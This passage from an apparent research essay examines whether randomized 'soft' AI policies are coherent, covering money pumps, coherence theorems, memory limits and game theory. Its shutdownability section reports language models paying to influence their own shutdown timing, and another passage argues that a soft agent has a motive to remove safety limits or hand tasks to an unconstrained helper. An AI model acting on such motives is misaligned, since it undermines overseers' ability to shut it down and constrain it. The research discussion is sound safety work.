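The simplest reply is that a sensible soft agent would carry out the action it drew. *Resolute choice* is the policy of carrying out a plan because it was best when the agent adopted it, even if something else ranks higher in a fresh evaluation. Before the draw, the plan to keep the drawn action scores 1.698, and the plan to pay 0.6 to draw again scores 1.098. A resolute agent adopts the first plan and refuses every redraw. It also refuses to swap A for B, so Gustafsson's trader can't charge it for protection from a swap it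 would never make.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay by a user named Ihor, makes this reply the centre of a broader case against expected utility. Ihor starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows from two conditions. *Dynamic consistency* means that the agent follows through on its plans. *Consequentialism*, in a technical sense close to decision-tree separability, means that the agent's choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. Ihor argues that an agent needs only dynamic consistency to avoid exploitation, so it can give up consequentialism and violate independence without becoming exploitable. He credits the theory of resolute choice to a 1990 book by Edward McClennen.

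Ihor also claimed at first that a *sophisticated* chooser is safe. Such an agent predicts what it will want later and chooses accordingly, without binding itself to a plan. In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated choosers can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free, which is the usual definition of being money-pumped. Ihor accepted the point and added a note to the essay.

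Foresight can reduce an agent's losses to the redraw pump. Suppose a seller announces five chances to redraw at 0.6 each and will make every offer whatever the agent does. A short-sighted agent pays five times. A sophisticated agent knows that it will accept the last offer in any case, so it declines the first four and pays once. It would also pay nearly 0.6 beforehand to have all five offers withdrawn. Withdrawing only the last would not help, because the agent would then accept the fourth. If there is no last offer, the agent has no final choice from which to reason backwards, and it is unclear what a sophisticated agent should do.

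A resolute agent avoids even the single fee, but Gustafsson argues that resolute choice fails as a defence of the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers a redraw once it has drawn C but carries out C anyway, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice. If adopting the plan changed what it prefers, it escaped the pump by giving up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. It might instead make itself unable to redraw, but the original problem did not include that option, and someone could charge for it.

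Ihor answers with the example of an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. He says its preference was always about the whole trajectory, so it never has to change its mind or act against itself. One commenter replies that an agent that satisfies independence also sticks to its plans, and that Ihor needs a case where an agent evaluating its options afresh would favor departing from the plan. Another argues that the growth-maximizer behaves like an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth, and that such an agent satisfies independence. Ihor disputes this, arguing that the two differ when gains are added to wealth rather than multiplied by it.

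Whoever is right about that, the example offers soft policies limited help. V ranks keeping the first draw higher beforehand and redrawing higher afterwards, so following V means departing from the plan. A defender of soft policies has to explain why the later evaluation should not count.

Gustafsson discusses an example from Machina that suggests one way to explain an apparent violation of independence. A mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. When Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat and has no wish to toss again. Gustafsson reads the mother as caring about fairness, so a treat awarded by a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat awarded by her own choice. If the outcomes are described that way, she doesn't violate independence. Thornley gives the same kind of explanation for people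 whose choices seem to violate independence because they would be disappointed to miss a nearly certain prize. Ihor raises the familiar objection that describing outcomes finely enough can excuse any behaviour.

One such description is more natural than the rest for a soft agent. When a language model writes a response word by word, the KL divergence of its policy from π0 is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, given the words so far. An agent that re-evaluates halfway through can therefore compare its next steps with what π0 would do from that point, without counting the earlier steps again. If it does, the policy it finds best at that point is the one it planned at the start.

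The same accounting applies to redraws. If π0 is a rule that draws an action and carries it out, an agent that has drawn A follows π0 by carrying out A and departs from it by redrawing. The pump works on an agent that forgets this and judges the drawn action as if it had deliberately chosen that action with probability 1.

This answers Gustafsson's complaint about acting against one's preferences, because the agent no longer wants to redraw. But it gives up decision-tree separability, since the agent has to remember that A came from a draw, and Gustafsson would ask why the agent should care about that. The mother can answer that she cares about fairness, while a soft agent has to appeal to its original reason for staying close to π0.

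Another commenter on Ihor's essay disliked resolute choice because it relies on a special moment when the agent fixes its plan. This is a smaller worry for a system that answers one prompt at a time than for an agent that runs for months and keeps receiving new tasks, because the first system has an obvious moment to fix its plan, when the prompt arrives.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that mathematical theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, and have inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, identifies the agents whose preferences fit an expected-utility function, but it doesn't concern losses.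 Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, specifically its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments connect violations with losses, but Thornley points out that they depend on premises one can reject. His main example is completeness. An agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album might trade the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to trade back. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. He shows that an agent that plans ahead can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences.

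The rule does not help the KL-regularized agent, whose preferences are already complete. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent that refuses to pay turns down the lottery, which has a net score of 1.502. If the lottery then yields A, the agent must choose between A (0.697) and B (1.084). Both are worse than what it turned down, so the rule forbids both.

Another of Thornley's points does apply here. Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, whereas the AI argument is a prediction about what advanced systems will do. That prediction relies on the premise that their choices will not depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. Thornley thinks this premise is easy to doubt, because an agent that remembers what it gave up can avoid the losses.

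His critics on LessWrong thought the title was wrong. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. The same critic found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter suggested three: a system for which ranking everything would take too much computation, one that copies incomplete human values, and one that falls back on a default action in unfamiliar situations.

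The first critic also argued that nobody held the extreme view Thornley was attacking, since an AI could obviously violate the axioms in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying a much weaker claim, namely that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He also didn't object to people calling the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem, as long as they did not infer that claim from it.

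Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Thornley is right that the theorems he lists don't establish the conclusion, but Green's theorem comes close for independence. Green proves that people who violate independence can be led to dominated results if they satisfy the other axioms and accept each exchange on its current merits. Thornley mentions Green's paper and objects that it assumes those other axioms. That is a fair objection to using the theorem as a proof that all rational agents maximize expected utility, but it hardly helps an agent that violates only independence. The KL-regularized agent nearly fits that description, and the assumption it can most plausibly reject is the one about how it responds to offers.

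### Which soft agents lose money

The charge succeeds against a KL-regularized agent that uses V to reconsider each action it draws, counts fees as lost reward, and receives offers to redraw or swap. Foresight reduces this agent's losses but doesn't eliminate them. The charge fails against an agent that carries out its draw because it is resolute, because it measures divergence from where it now stands, or because its program has no step for reconsidering.

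A language model that samples a response and sends it is in the last group. Its developers used the KL penalty to shape its probabilities during training, and the sampling step does not calculate V again. Such an agent acts once per draw and pays no redraw fees. Its loss from soft optimization is the proxy reward it forgoes, which is 0.815 in the three-action example. Whether that is a real loss depends on how far one can trust the proxy.

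Gustafsson would say that the rarity of money pumps is irrelevant, because he is assessing the preferences, not predicting losses. An engineer can accept this and still reasonably ask how often the offers will come. This matters even more for predictions about advanced AI. Green suggests that if people learn their preferences, exploitable ones would tend to disappear. But training can discourage an agent from taking bad trades only if the agent meets such trades during training. Even then, the agent could learn to stick to the options it draws at random while remaining a soft optimizer.

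It is also unclear whether competition favours agents that satisfy independence. When a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asked whether such agents would gain control of more resources in a free market, another answered that it depends on the measure. Agents that maximize expected resources will do well if we count expected resources, and other agents will do well on other measures.

A resolute soft agent can still make bad trades. Suppose someone asks it to give up 1 unit of reward for nothing, and the reference policy accepts such offers half the time. With β = 1, the KL-regularized agent still accepts 27% of the time. This results from acting at random and involves no inconsistency, but an agent that receives thousands of such offers will lose a lot. Its designers can reduce the loss by raising β or choosing a reference policy that accepts them less often.

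Redraws are a more realistic concern than traders, because any software that lets an agent review a proposed action and try again offers them. If the agent reviews its draws by V, it wastes some computing time. If it reviews them by proxy reward, it moves closer to maximizing. For example, if a KL-regularized agent keeps A when it draws it and otherwise redraws once, the probability of A rises from 0.37 to 0.60. Adding a retry option can therefore make an agent much less soft, even if it is harmlessly soft when it acts once.

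## Defences of random choice that need no adversary

The money pumps work on an agent that values the random draw itself, but an agent can also act at random without valuing randomness. It may do so because it cannot search for long, because its designers had their own reasons, because it does not rank its options, or because it does not remember what it has already done. None of these explanations requires an opponent, but some justify a kind of randomness that neither soft policy has.

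### Softness as a limit or a cost

In work published in 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun interpreted the KL term as the resources an agent uses to think. The agent starts with habits, which π0 describes. Deliberation moves its probabilities away from π0 and uses up time and energy, and each unit of divergence counts as a loss of 1/β in reward. On this reading, proxy reward is an ordinary utility function, and V is what the agent has left after that loss.

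A simple search procedure produces a soft policy in this way. The agent draws a candidate action from π0 and keeps it with probability exp(β(r(a) − r*)), where r* is the highest available reward. Otherwise it draws again. The action it keeps has exactly the KL-regularized distribution. In the three-action example with β = 1, the agent always keeps A, keeps B 37% of the time and keeps C 5% of the time, and it needs 3.7 candidates on average. With β = 3 it needs 8.3, and an agent that accepts only A needs 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can draw until it finds a candidate in the top half, which takes two draws on average. An agent that has time for only a few candidates will therefore follow a soft policy, whether or not it likes randomness.

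This account is plausible for a creature or program that searches as it acts, but it fits language models badly. Producing a word takes as much computation after fine-tuning as before, so a deployed model saves no computation by staying close to π0. Its developers imposed the penalty during training, for other reasons.

The quantilizer's cap can likewise count as a limit on the agent. Either way, randomizing does not make the agent incoherent, because it still maximizes an ordinary utility function as far as its limits allow.

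But an agent that merely faces a limit has a reason to get round it, even if it chooses well within that limit. The KL-regularized agent's best achievable score rises from 1.698 at β = 1 to 2.293 at β = 3, so it would give up as much as 0.595 in reward for that increase in β, which lowers the penalty on deliberation. The quantilizer's expected reward is 2.2 with its cap and 3 without it, so it would give up as much as 0.8 to have the cap removed.

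If the limit comes from the cost of computing, the agent's wish for faster hardware may be harmless, but its softness fades as computing gets cheaper. Stronger search then makes a flawed proxy dangerous. If designers added the limit as a safety measure, the agent has a motive to remove it or to hand the task to a helper that lacks it. The defence shows that a soft agent can be coherent, but the agent it describes would prefer not to be soft.

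### The designer's choice

Perhaps the designers' rationality is what matters, rather than the agent's. Designers can build a constraint into an agent without assuming that the agent would agree to it. Icard asks whether someone designing an agent, with all the time they needed, would ever build in a random element.

The averaging argument applies to designers too. Suppose a designer can list the three actions and thinks that A does 50 units of unmeasured harm with probability s. A is then worth 3 − 50s on average, and B is worth 2. The designer should build an agent that always takes A if s is below 2%, and always takes B if s is above 2%. No value of s makes either soft policy better than both always taking A and always taking B.

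But designers usually can't list the actions. A language model has far more possible responses than anyone could inspect, and its developers have to choose a rule before they know what it will be asked. Drawing an ordinary response from π0 is much easier than finding the best ordinary response. Icard defends randomizing in such cases by arguing that someone who has no more time to think should take whichever option looks best, which may involve a random draw. He admits that this principle is banal. It is compatible with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view, which Icard quotes, that some non-random method always does better but takes more thought.

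Medical researchers randomize for similar reasons. They can balance the treatment and placebo groups for age, but not for a factor that nobody has thought of. Assigning patients at random makes it unlikely that large groups will differ much in any such factor. A researcher with a probability for every possible factor would do better to pick the most informative assignment, but few have such probabilities.

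Icard also distinguishes trials meant to teach the researcher something from trials meant to convince someone else. A regulator may suspect any assignment the researcher picked by hand. Similarly, an AI developer could show an auditor the reference policy and the fraction q, and the auditor could check the quantilizer's bound on harm without trusting the developer's opinion of particular actions. However, an auditor who looks for the weak point in whatever the developer submits is close to an adversary.

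The designer needs the draw to be unrelated to the errors in r, and a coin is only one way to get that. Suppose a program samples from π0 using a fixed list of random-looking numbers, so that it always gives the same response to the same prompt. If the designer has no idea which response that will be, the program has the same expected value as one that makes a fresh draw each time. Fresh draws are worth more only if someone else could learn the list, or if the same situation comes up repeatedly and the results interact.

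A designer can therefore have good reasons to build either soft policy, at least as a substitute that takes less work than judging actions one by one. But these are not reasons for an agent that cares only about r to approve, and it would still see the random draw as a loss that someone else had imposed on it.

### Options the agent does not rank

An agent with incomplete preferences may choose at random because it has no preference between its options. Thornley, who defended such preferences against money pumps, wants to use them to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent would prefer doing a job well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but would have no preference between a short run and a long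 one.

Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent should still lack a preference after someone improves the long run.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. To train for this, they put the agent through a series of runs in the same environment and set the reward for collecting a coin to

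λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, i is the run's place in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and N is the number of earlier runs of the same length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by 0.949, and switching multiplies it by 1.054. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't tell the runs apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in each. Choosing each length half the time gives an average factor of 1.001 on the second run, compared with 0.949 for always choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of two or more runs, the best policy chooses all lengths equally often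 and collects as much as possible given the length.

They tested this reward in small grids. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coin value that the agent collects given the length of its run. They also measured *neutrality*, the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of run length. Neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses two lengths equally often.

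After 131,072 runs, agents with a conventional reward nearly always pressed the button, and they scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. In a different grid, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, or a tenth as much. This is some evidence that the agents had learned something other than indifference.

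Choosing at random between two known lengths of time before shutdown wouldn't keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The important step is to show that such an agent also won't give anything up to change the odds of being shut down early. The argument is that someone content to let a coin decide would be foolish to give something up to bias the coin. Thornley proves that the agent won't do so if it meets several further conditions, one of which is close to this principle.

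Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the method on neural networks. They trained agents on many grids and measured them on new ones. With two standard training algorithms, neutrality rose from 0 to about 0.75. Usefulness was 11% higher than with a conventional reward for one algorithm and 17% higher for the other. They had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suspect that random choice keeps the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

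They also fine-tuned language models to choose when they would be shut down and how well they would do a task. In October 2026 the team found that the order of the options had partly caused some of its earlier results with language models, so it reran those experiments with larger models and shuffled options. In one test from the updated *Towards shutdownable agents*, a model has to summarize a legal case and can spend effort to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late, but makes a late shutdown so much more likely that the expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A model that maximizes expected score should therefore spend the effort, while the kind of model Thornley wants should not.

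| Model | Neutrality, conventional reward | Neutrality, new reward | Pays to influence shutdown, conventional reward | Pays to influence shutdown, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

The new reward made all four models much more neutral. Because the team estimated neutrality from only eight answers per prompt, a perfectly neutral model would score about 0.90. Paying fell, as predicted, but this effect was much weaker, and every model still paid in about two thirds of its answers or more. When the gain from paying was small, the rates fell further, to between 45% and 73%.

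General noise does not explain the change. More noise would push every rate towards 50%, but two of the four models fell slightly below 50% on the small-gain test. All four still nearly always refused to pay when paying would also lower the expected score. Raising the original Qwen model's sampling temperature to 1.6, which makes its answers more random, changed its rates of paying by at most about two percentage points.

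Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a neutral agent gives up everything it could have gained by choosing a longer run. In the main grid, the new agents collect 2.5 in coins on average if they play perfectly, compared with 3 for an agent that always presses the button. Adding coins that only a long run can reach can make this loss as large as one likes. The usefulness score does not reflect the loss, because it compares the agent only with others whose runs have the same length.

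Thornley and colleagues chose that score because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs. They also expect the loss to matter less in practice. A deployed agent can rarely determine its shutdown time with certainty, and it can still do its best for each possible shutdown time. They have not yet tested whether such agents are useful in this broader sense.

The proposal shows that an agent can choose at random without preferring a mixture to both of its parts, so Green's way of making money from people who like mixtures doesn't work on it. But it offers little support for soft policies. Both papers list another possible way to train for neutrality, a KL penalty with a reference policy that chooses at random. Suppose the reference policy chooses each length half the time, and the long run earns 3 more units of reward than the short one. With β = 1, the KL-regularized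 policy takes the long run 95% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time. Both policies respond to a ranking of the options, which Thornley's agents are supposed to lack.

### Too little memory

The reward in the shutdown experiments produces random choice partly because the agent cannot remember its earlier runs. Icard argues that limited memory gives even an otherwise ideally rational agent a reason to randomize. The case he describes comes from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in the early 1970s.

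An agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the agent has to keep guessing which is true. It has only two internal states, one for each guess, so it can't count or store tosses. Each toss can move it from one state to the other.

One deterministic rule is to guess 0.99 until the first tails and 0.9 from then on. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time, because a 0.99 coin has a 37% chance of showing no tails by then and a 0.9 coin has almost certainly shown one. After 200 tosses it is right 57% of the time, and after 500 it is barely better than chance. Guessing from the latest toss alone is right only 54.5% of the time, however many tosses there have been.

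Randomizing fixes the problem. The agent still switches to guessing 0.9 when it sees tails, but each later heads gives it a 3% chance of switching back to 0.99. With a 0.99 coin, tails are so rare that the agent spends most of its time on the correct guess. With a 0.9 coin, tails are common enough that it keeps returning to 0.9, which is correct. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77% of the time, however long the sequence gets.

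The averaging argument fails here because it depends on a random agent being equivalent to a one-off lottery over deterministic agents, which can't beat the best of them. This equivalence holds if the deterministic agents can have as much memory as they need, but no lottery over deterministic two-state agents behaves like the random one. After 500 tosses, none of these deterministic agents is right more than 54.5% of the time, so no lottery over them is either.

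A puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, the *absent-minded driver*, has the same structure. In one version, a driver passes two identical junctions on the way home. Turning off at the first leads to a dead end worth 0, turning off at the second leads home, worth 3, and driving straight through both leads to a motel worth 1. The driver can't tell the junctions apart and won't remember having passed one. Always turning therefore yields 0 and never turning yields 1. If the driver turns with probability t at each junction, the expected utility is

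3t(1 − t) + (1 − t)² = 1 + t − 2t²

The expected payoff is highest at t = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. To achieve this, the driver must randomize separately at each junction. Tossing a coin once before setting out, to choose between always turning and never turning, would not help, because it yields at most 1.

The driver has ordinary utilities over where the journey ends and doesn't violate independence. Expected utility is a curved function of t only because the driver has to use the same t twice. The KL-regularized agent's V is curved even when the agent acts once and remembers everything.

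The driver also has no reason to abandon the plan midway, as Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry pointed out in reply to Piccione and Rubinstein. Under the plan, the driver reaches the second junction three quarters as often as the first, so on arriving at a junction the probability that it is the first is 4/7. Turning is then worth 3/7 · 3, or 9/7. Going straight is worth 4/7 · 3/2 + 3/7 · 1, which is also 9/7, since a driver who continues past the first junction and follows the plan at the second can expect 3/2. Because the two values are equal, the driver can carry out whichever action the draw selects and would gain nothing by drawing again.

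### Randomness and memory in complexity theory

Complexity theorists similarly ask whether a program that tosses coins can solve problems that a deterministic program with equally little memory cannot. The class *L* contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The class *BPL* also allows coin tosses and a small chance of error. When Icard wrote in 2019, most researchers expected the two classes to contain the same problems.

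In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness does not make any more yes-or-no problems solvable in logarithmic memory. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the proof among the main results of a release that solved 372 open problems. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed within days. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) calls L = BPL one of the great conjectures about removing randomness from computation, although hardly anyone had doubted it.

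The result does not affect Icard's argument, because L and BPL ignore constant factors. A deterministic program that needs ten times as many bits as the random one still counts as using logarithmic memory. For an agent of fixed size, constant factors matter. A deterministic agent with eleven states can beat the random two-state agent by switching to a guess of 0.9 whenever it sees tails and switching back after ten heads in a row. In the long run it is right about 78% of the time. But eleven states take four bits of memory and two states take one, so the random agent does nearly as well with a quarter of the memory.

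The two settings also differ in that a program in L can reread its input any number of times, whereas Icard's agent sees each toss only once. His example of a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different customers came in a year depends on the same limitation. If the owner sees each visit once and can't keep a full list, no deterministic method gives a good estimate for every possible sequence of visits, but a randomized method can.

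### Memory and soft policies

A language model has access to its current conversation but not to the answers it gave other users who asked the same question, unless someone gives it a record. If the value of an answer depends on how often the model gives it elsewhere, the model is in the same position as the absent-minded driver, and a random choice may be the only way to vary its answers.

A longer version of Icard's stop-sign example shows how this can favour randomness. The driver meets 35 signs, each with a 10% chance that an officer is present, and skipping a sign in front of an officer brings a fine of 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the one before, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total. A driver with a memory should stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver with no memory pays 28.1 by always stopping, but expects to pay 27.4 by skipping each sign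 with probability 0.1.

A KL-regularized policy could produce that probability. If the reference policy stops half the time and r is the expected payoff at a single sign, β = 2.44 makes the agent skip 10% of the signs. But the formula does not depend on the number of signs ahead. With only one sign on the route, the driver should always stop, yet this agent would still skip it 10% of the time. Limited memory can justify a random policy whose probabilities suit the whole run of decisions. A soft policy takes its probabilities from the reference policy and the reward of each action, so it would match the best random policy only by luck or careful tuning.

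## Why randomizing wins against an adversary who knows the policy

Limited memory gives an agent a reason to randomize over a run of decisions. An agent with perfect memory can also have a reason to randomize, even in a single decision, if it faces an opponent who knows its policy. The opponent can prepare for anything the policy makes certain, but not for the result of a random draw it hasn't seen.

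### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In the game *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each put a coin on a table, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Ann wins Bob's coin, and otherwise Bob wins hers. Zollman (2020) uses this game in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* to examine when anyone has good reason to prefer a random choice.

Suppose Bob knows Ann's policy before he chooses. If she always plays the same side of the coin, he plays the other side and she loses 1. But if she tosses a fair coin and keeps it covered, Bob has an even chance of winning whatever he does, so her expected payoff is 0.

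More generally, suppose Ann plays heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p − 1 if Bob plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. Bob picks whichever is lower, which leaves her with −|2p − 1|. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the fair coin is her minimax strategy.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved a general result about games of this kind. Let U(p, q) be Ann's expected payoff when she uses the mixed strategy p and Bob uses q. The *minimax theorem* says that

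max over p of [ min over q of U(p, q) ] = min over q of [ max over p of U(p, q) ]

On the left, Ann chooses first and Bob replies, knowing her probabilities. On the right, the roles are reversed. The theorem implies that the order makes no difference, so players lose nothing by revealing a minimax mixed strategy. Both sides equal the *value* of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies. Without mixed strategies, whoever chooses first in matching pennies is sure to lose.

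The theorem assumes two players, each with finitely many pure strategies, whose payoffs always sum to zero. It also assumes that the players randomize independently and care about their expected payoffs. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that payoffs summing to another constant work equally well.

Against an adversary, making an action more rewarding can be a reason to play it less often. Suppose that a match on heads pays Ann 3 instead of 1, at Bob's expense. Bob now has more reason to avoid heads, and Ann's minimax strategy is to play heads a third of the time instead of half, which guarantees her 1/3 on average. A KL-regularized policy does the opposite, since raising the reward of one action always raises its probability. The presence of an adversary can therefore justify randomizing without justifying the probabilities that a soft policy uses. Justifying those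 requires specifying what the adversary can do.

### Why this fits expected utility

Like V, the objective behind the KL-regularized policy, Ann's guaranteed payoff, −|2p − 1|, can be higher for a mixture than for either pure strategy. But Ann does not violate the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries over outcomes. If Bob knows her policy, choosing heads for certain or tails for certain gives her a certain loss, while the fair coin gives her a 50% chance of winning. The fair coin's lottery is not a mixture of the other two, because any mixture of two certain losses is a certain loss.

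The averaging argument does not apply here, because the reward for heads depends on how Bob responds to Ann's policy. If Ann is certain to play heads, Bob plays tails and she gets −1. When she tosses a fair coin instead, Bob has to choose without knowing which side came up, and neither of his choices beats both sides.

For any fixed choice by Bob, Ann's expected payoff is a straight line in p, as expected utility theory requires. The expected payoff she can guarantee is the lower of the two lines at each p, and it peaks in the middle because Bob switches choices there.

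Expected utility theory therefore requires Ann to toss the coin. The earlier objection to soft policies was that they choose dominated lotteries if only proxy reward matters. But in matching pennies against an opponent who knows Ann's policy, the pure strategies are dominated.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

Revealing a policy can even be an advantage if the players' interests are not completely opposed. In the following game, a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first. The game is an example from Conitzer with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

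| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If both choose at the same time, the follower expects Up and goes Left, so the leader gets 2. But if the leader can make a binding and visible commitment to Down, the follower goes Right and the leader gets 3.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays Down with probability 0.51, the follower does slightly better by going Right, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 · 4 + 0.51 · 3 = 3.49. An even mixture yields 3.5 if the follower, who is now indifferent, goes Right.

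| Leader's approach | Follower's reply | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Left | 2 |
| Commit to Down | Right | 3 |
| Commit to 49% Up, 51% Down | Right | 3.49 |
| Commit to an even mixture | Right, if ties favour the leader | 3.5 |
| Toss a fair coin and reveal the result | Left after Up, Right after Down | 2.5 |

The last row shows why the follower must see the probabilities but not the draw. Conitzer points out that randomly choosing which action to commit to differs from committing to a mixed strategy. If the follower sees the selected action, the leader gets 2 after Up and 3 after Down, so a coin toss is worse than committing to Down.

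Such commitments are hard to keep. Once the follower has played Right, Up gives the leader 4 and Down gives 3, so a leader whose coin has selected Down would gain by playing Up instead. Merely announcing the commitment doesn't work, because the follower would expect the leader to break it. Ann isn't tempted to deviate when she and Bob both play their minimax strategies, because heads and tails are then worth the same to her.

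The power to commit, however, never hurts the leader in two-player games of this sort. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the range of payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium is at least as high as the range without commitment.

The exact even mixture is fragile because it relies on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favour. If the follower goes Left instead, the leader gets 1.5 rather than 3.5. The tie arises because the leader gains by shifting probability towards Up until any further shift would make the follower switch to Left. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixed strategy that depends on a tie in this way.

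Moving slightly away from that point breaks the tie but leaves little margin for error. At 51% Down, a follower who goes Left by mistake loses only 0.02 but lowers the leader's payoff by 2. At 60% Down, the leader gives up another 0.09 in expected payoff, but the follower loses 0.2 from the same mistake, so a careless follower is more likely to notice the difference. Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because replies that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff.

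How much a leader gains from mixing depends on how far the players' interests conflict. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý et al., 2025) studies games in which every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The follower's best reply to each of the leader's n actions gives the leader a random payoff, and the leader can commit to the action with the highest one. That payoff averages n/(n + 1), or 0.99 with 99 actions, so mixing can add almost nothing. In these games the follower's payoffs are unrelated to the leader's, whereas Bob wins exactly when Ann loses.

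### Patrols that attackers can watch

Security agencies face opponents who can study their routines. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize its road checkpoints and canine patrol routes (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that in some security games the defender should also announce the policy, but that announcing it may not matter for a stadium or concert hall, where any visitor could become a threat at any time.

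*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that the US Coast Guard started using in the port of Boston in April 2011. The Coast Guard's boats can't guard every site all the time, and an attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often they visit each one. The system therefore treats the Coast Guard as a leader who commits to a mixed strategy that the attacker knows. It lists the possible patrols, estimates how much each would protect each target, and calculates how often to use each patrol. It then draws a schedule at random.

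The program also allows for attackers who make mistakes. It assumes they are more likely to choose targets with higher payoffs but don't always choose the best one. The standard formula makes the probability of attacking a target proportional to exp(λ · payoff). This is a KL-regularized policy with a uniform reference policy and λ in place of β, but here it describes the attacker's mistakes rather than recommending how to choose. An and colleagues set λ to 1.5 after asking Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour what range was plausible.

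Simulations by An and colleagues show that unpredictability alone is not enough. Choosing patrols uniformly at random worked well only against attackers who also chose at random, because it gave valuable targets too little protection. When patrols were carried out with errors, a schedule designed for fallible attackers did better than one designed for perfectly rational attackers, at every level of attacker rationality tested. The schedule for rational attackers leaves many targets tied for the worst expected result for the defender, so a lapse at any of them creates a weak point.

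The evidence from the port is encouraging but weak. Before the change, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another. Afterwards that pattern disappeared, and the boats visited high-value areas more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. But there was no comparison port, and the crews received better patrol guidance at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the randomizing contributed.

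People can also mistake randomness for a fault. One user worried because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, about two hours go unused on average.

### Exponential weights

An agent that faces an adversary repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds. One well-known method, the *exponential-weights algorithm*, uses the same formula as a KL-regularized policy.

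In each round the agent picks one option and the adversary gives every option a reward between 0 and 1. The agent then sees all the rewards, including those of the options it did not pick. Let R_t(a) be the total reward that option a would have earned over the first t rounds. In the next round, the algorithm picks a with probability

p_{t+1}(a) = p_1(a) · exp(η R_t(a)) / Z_t

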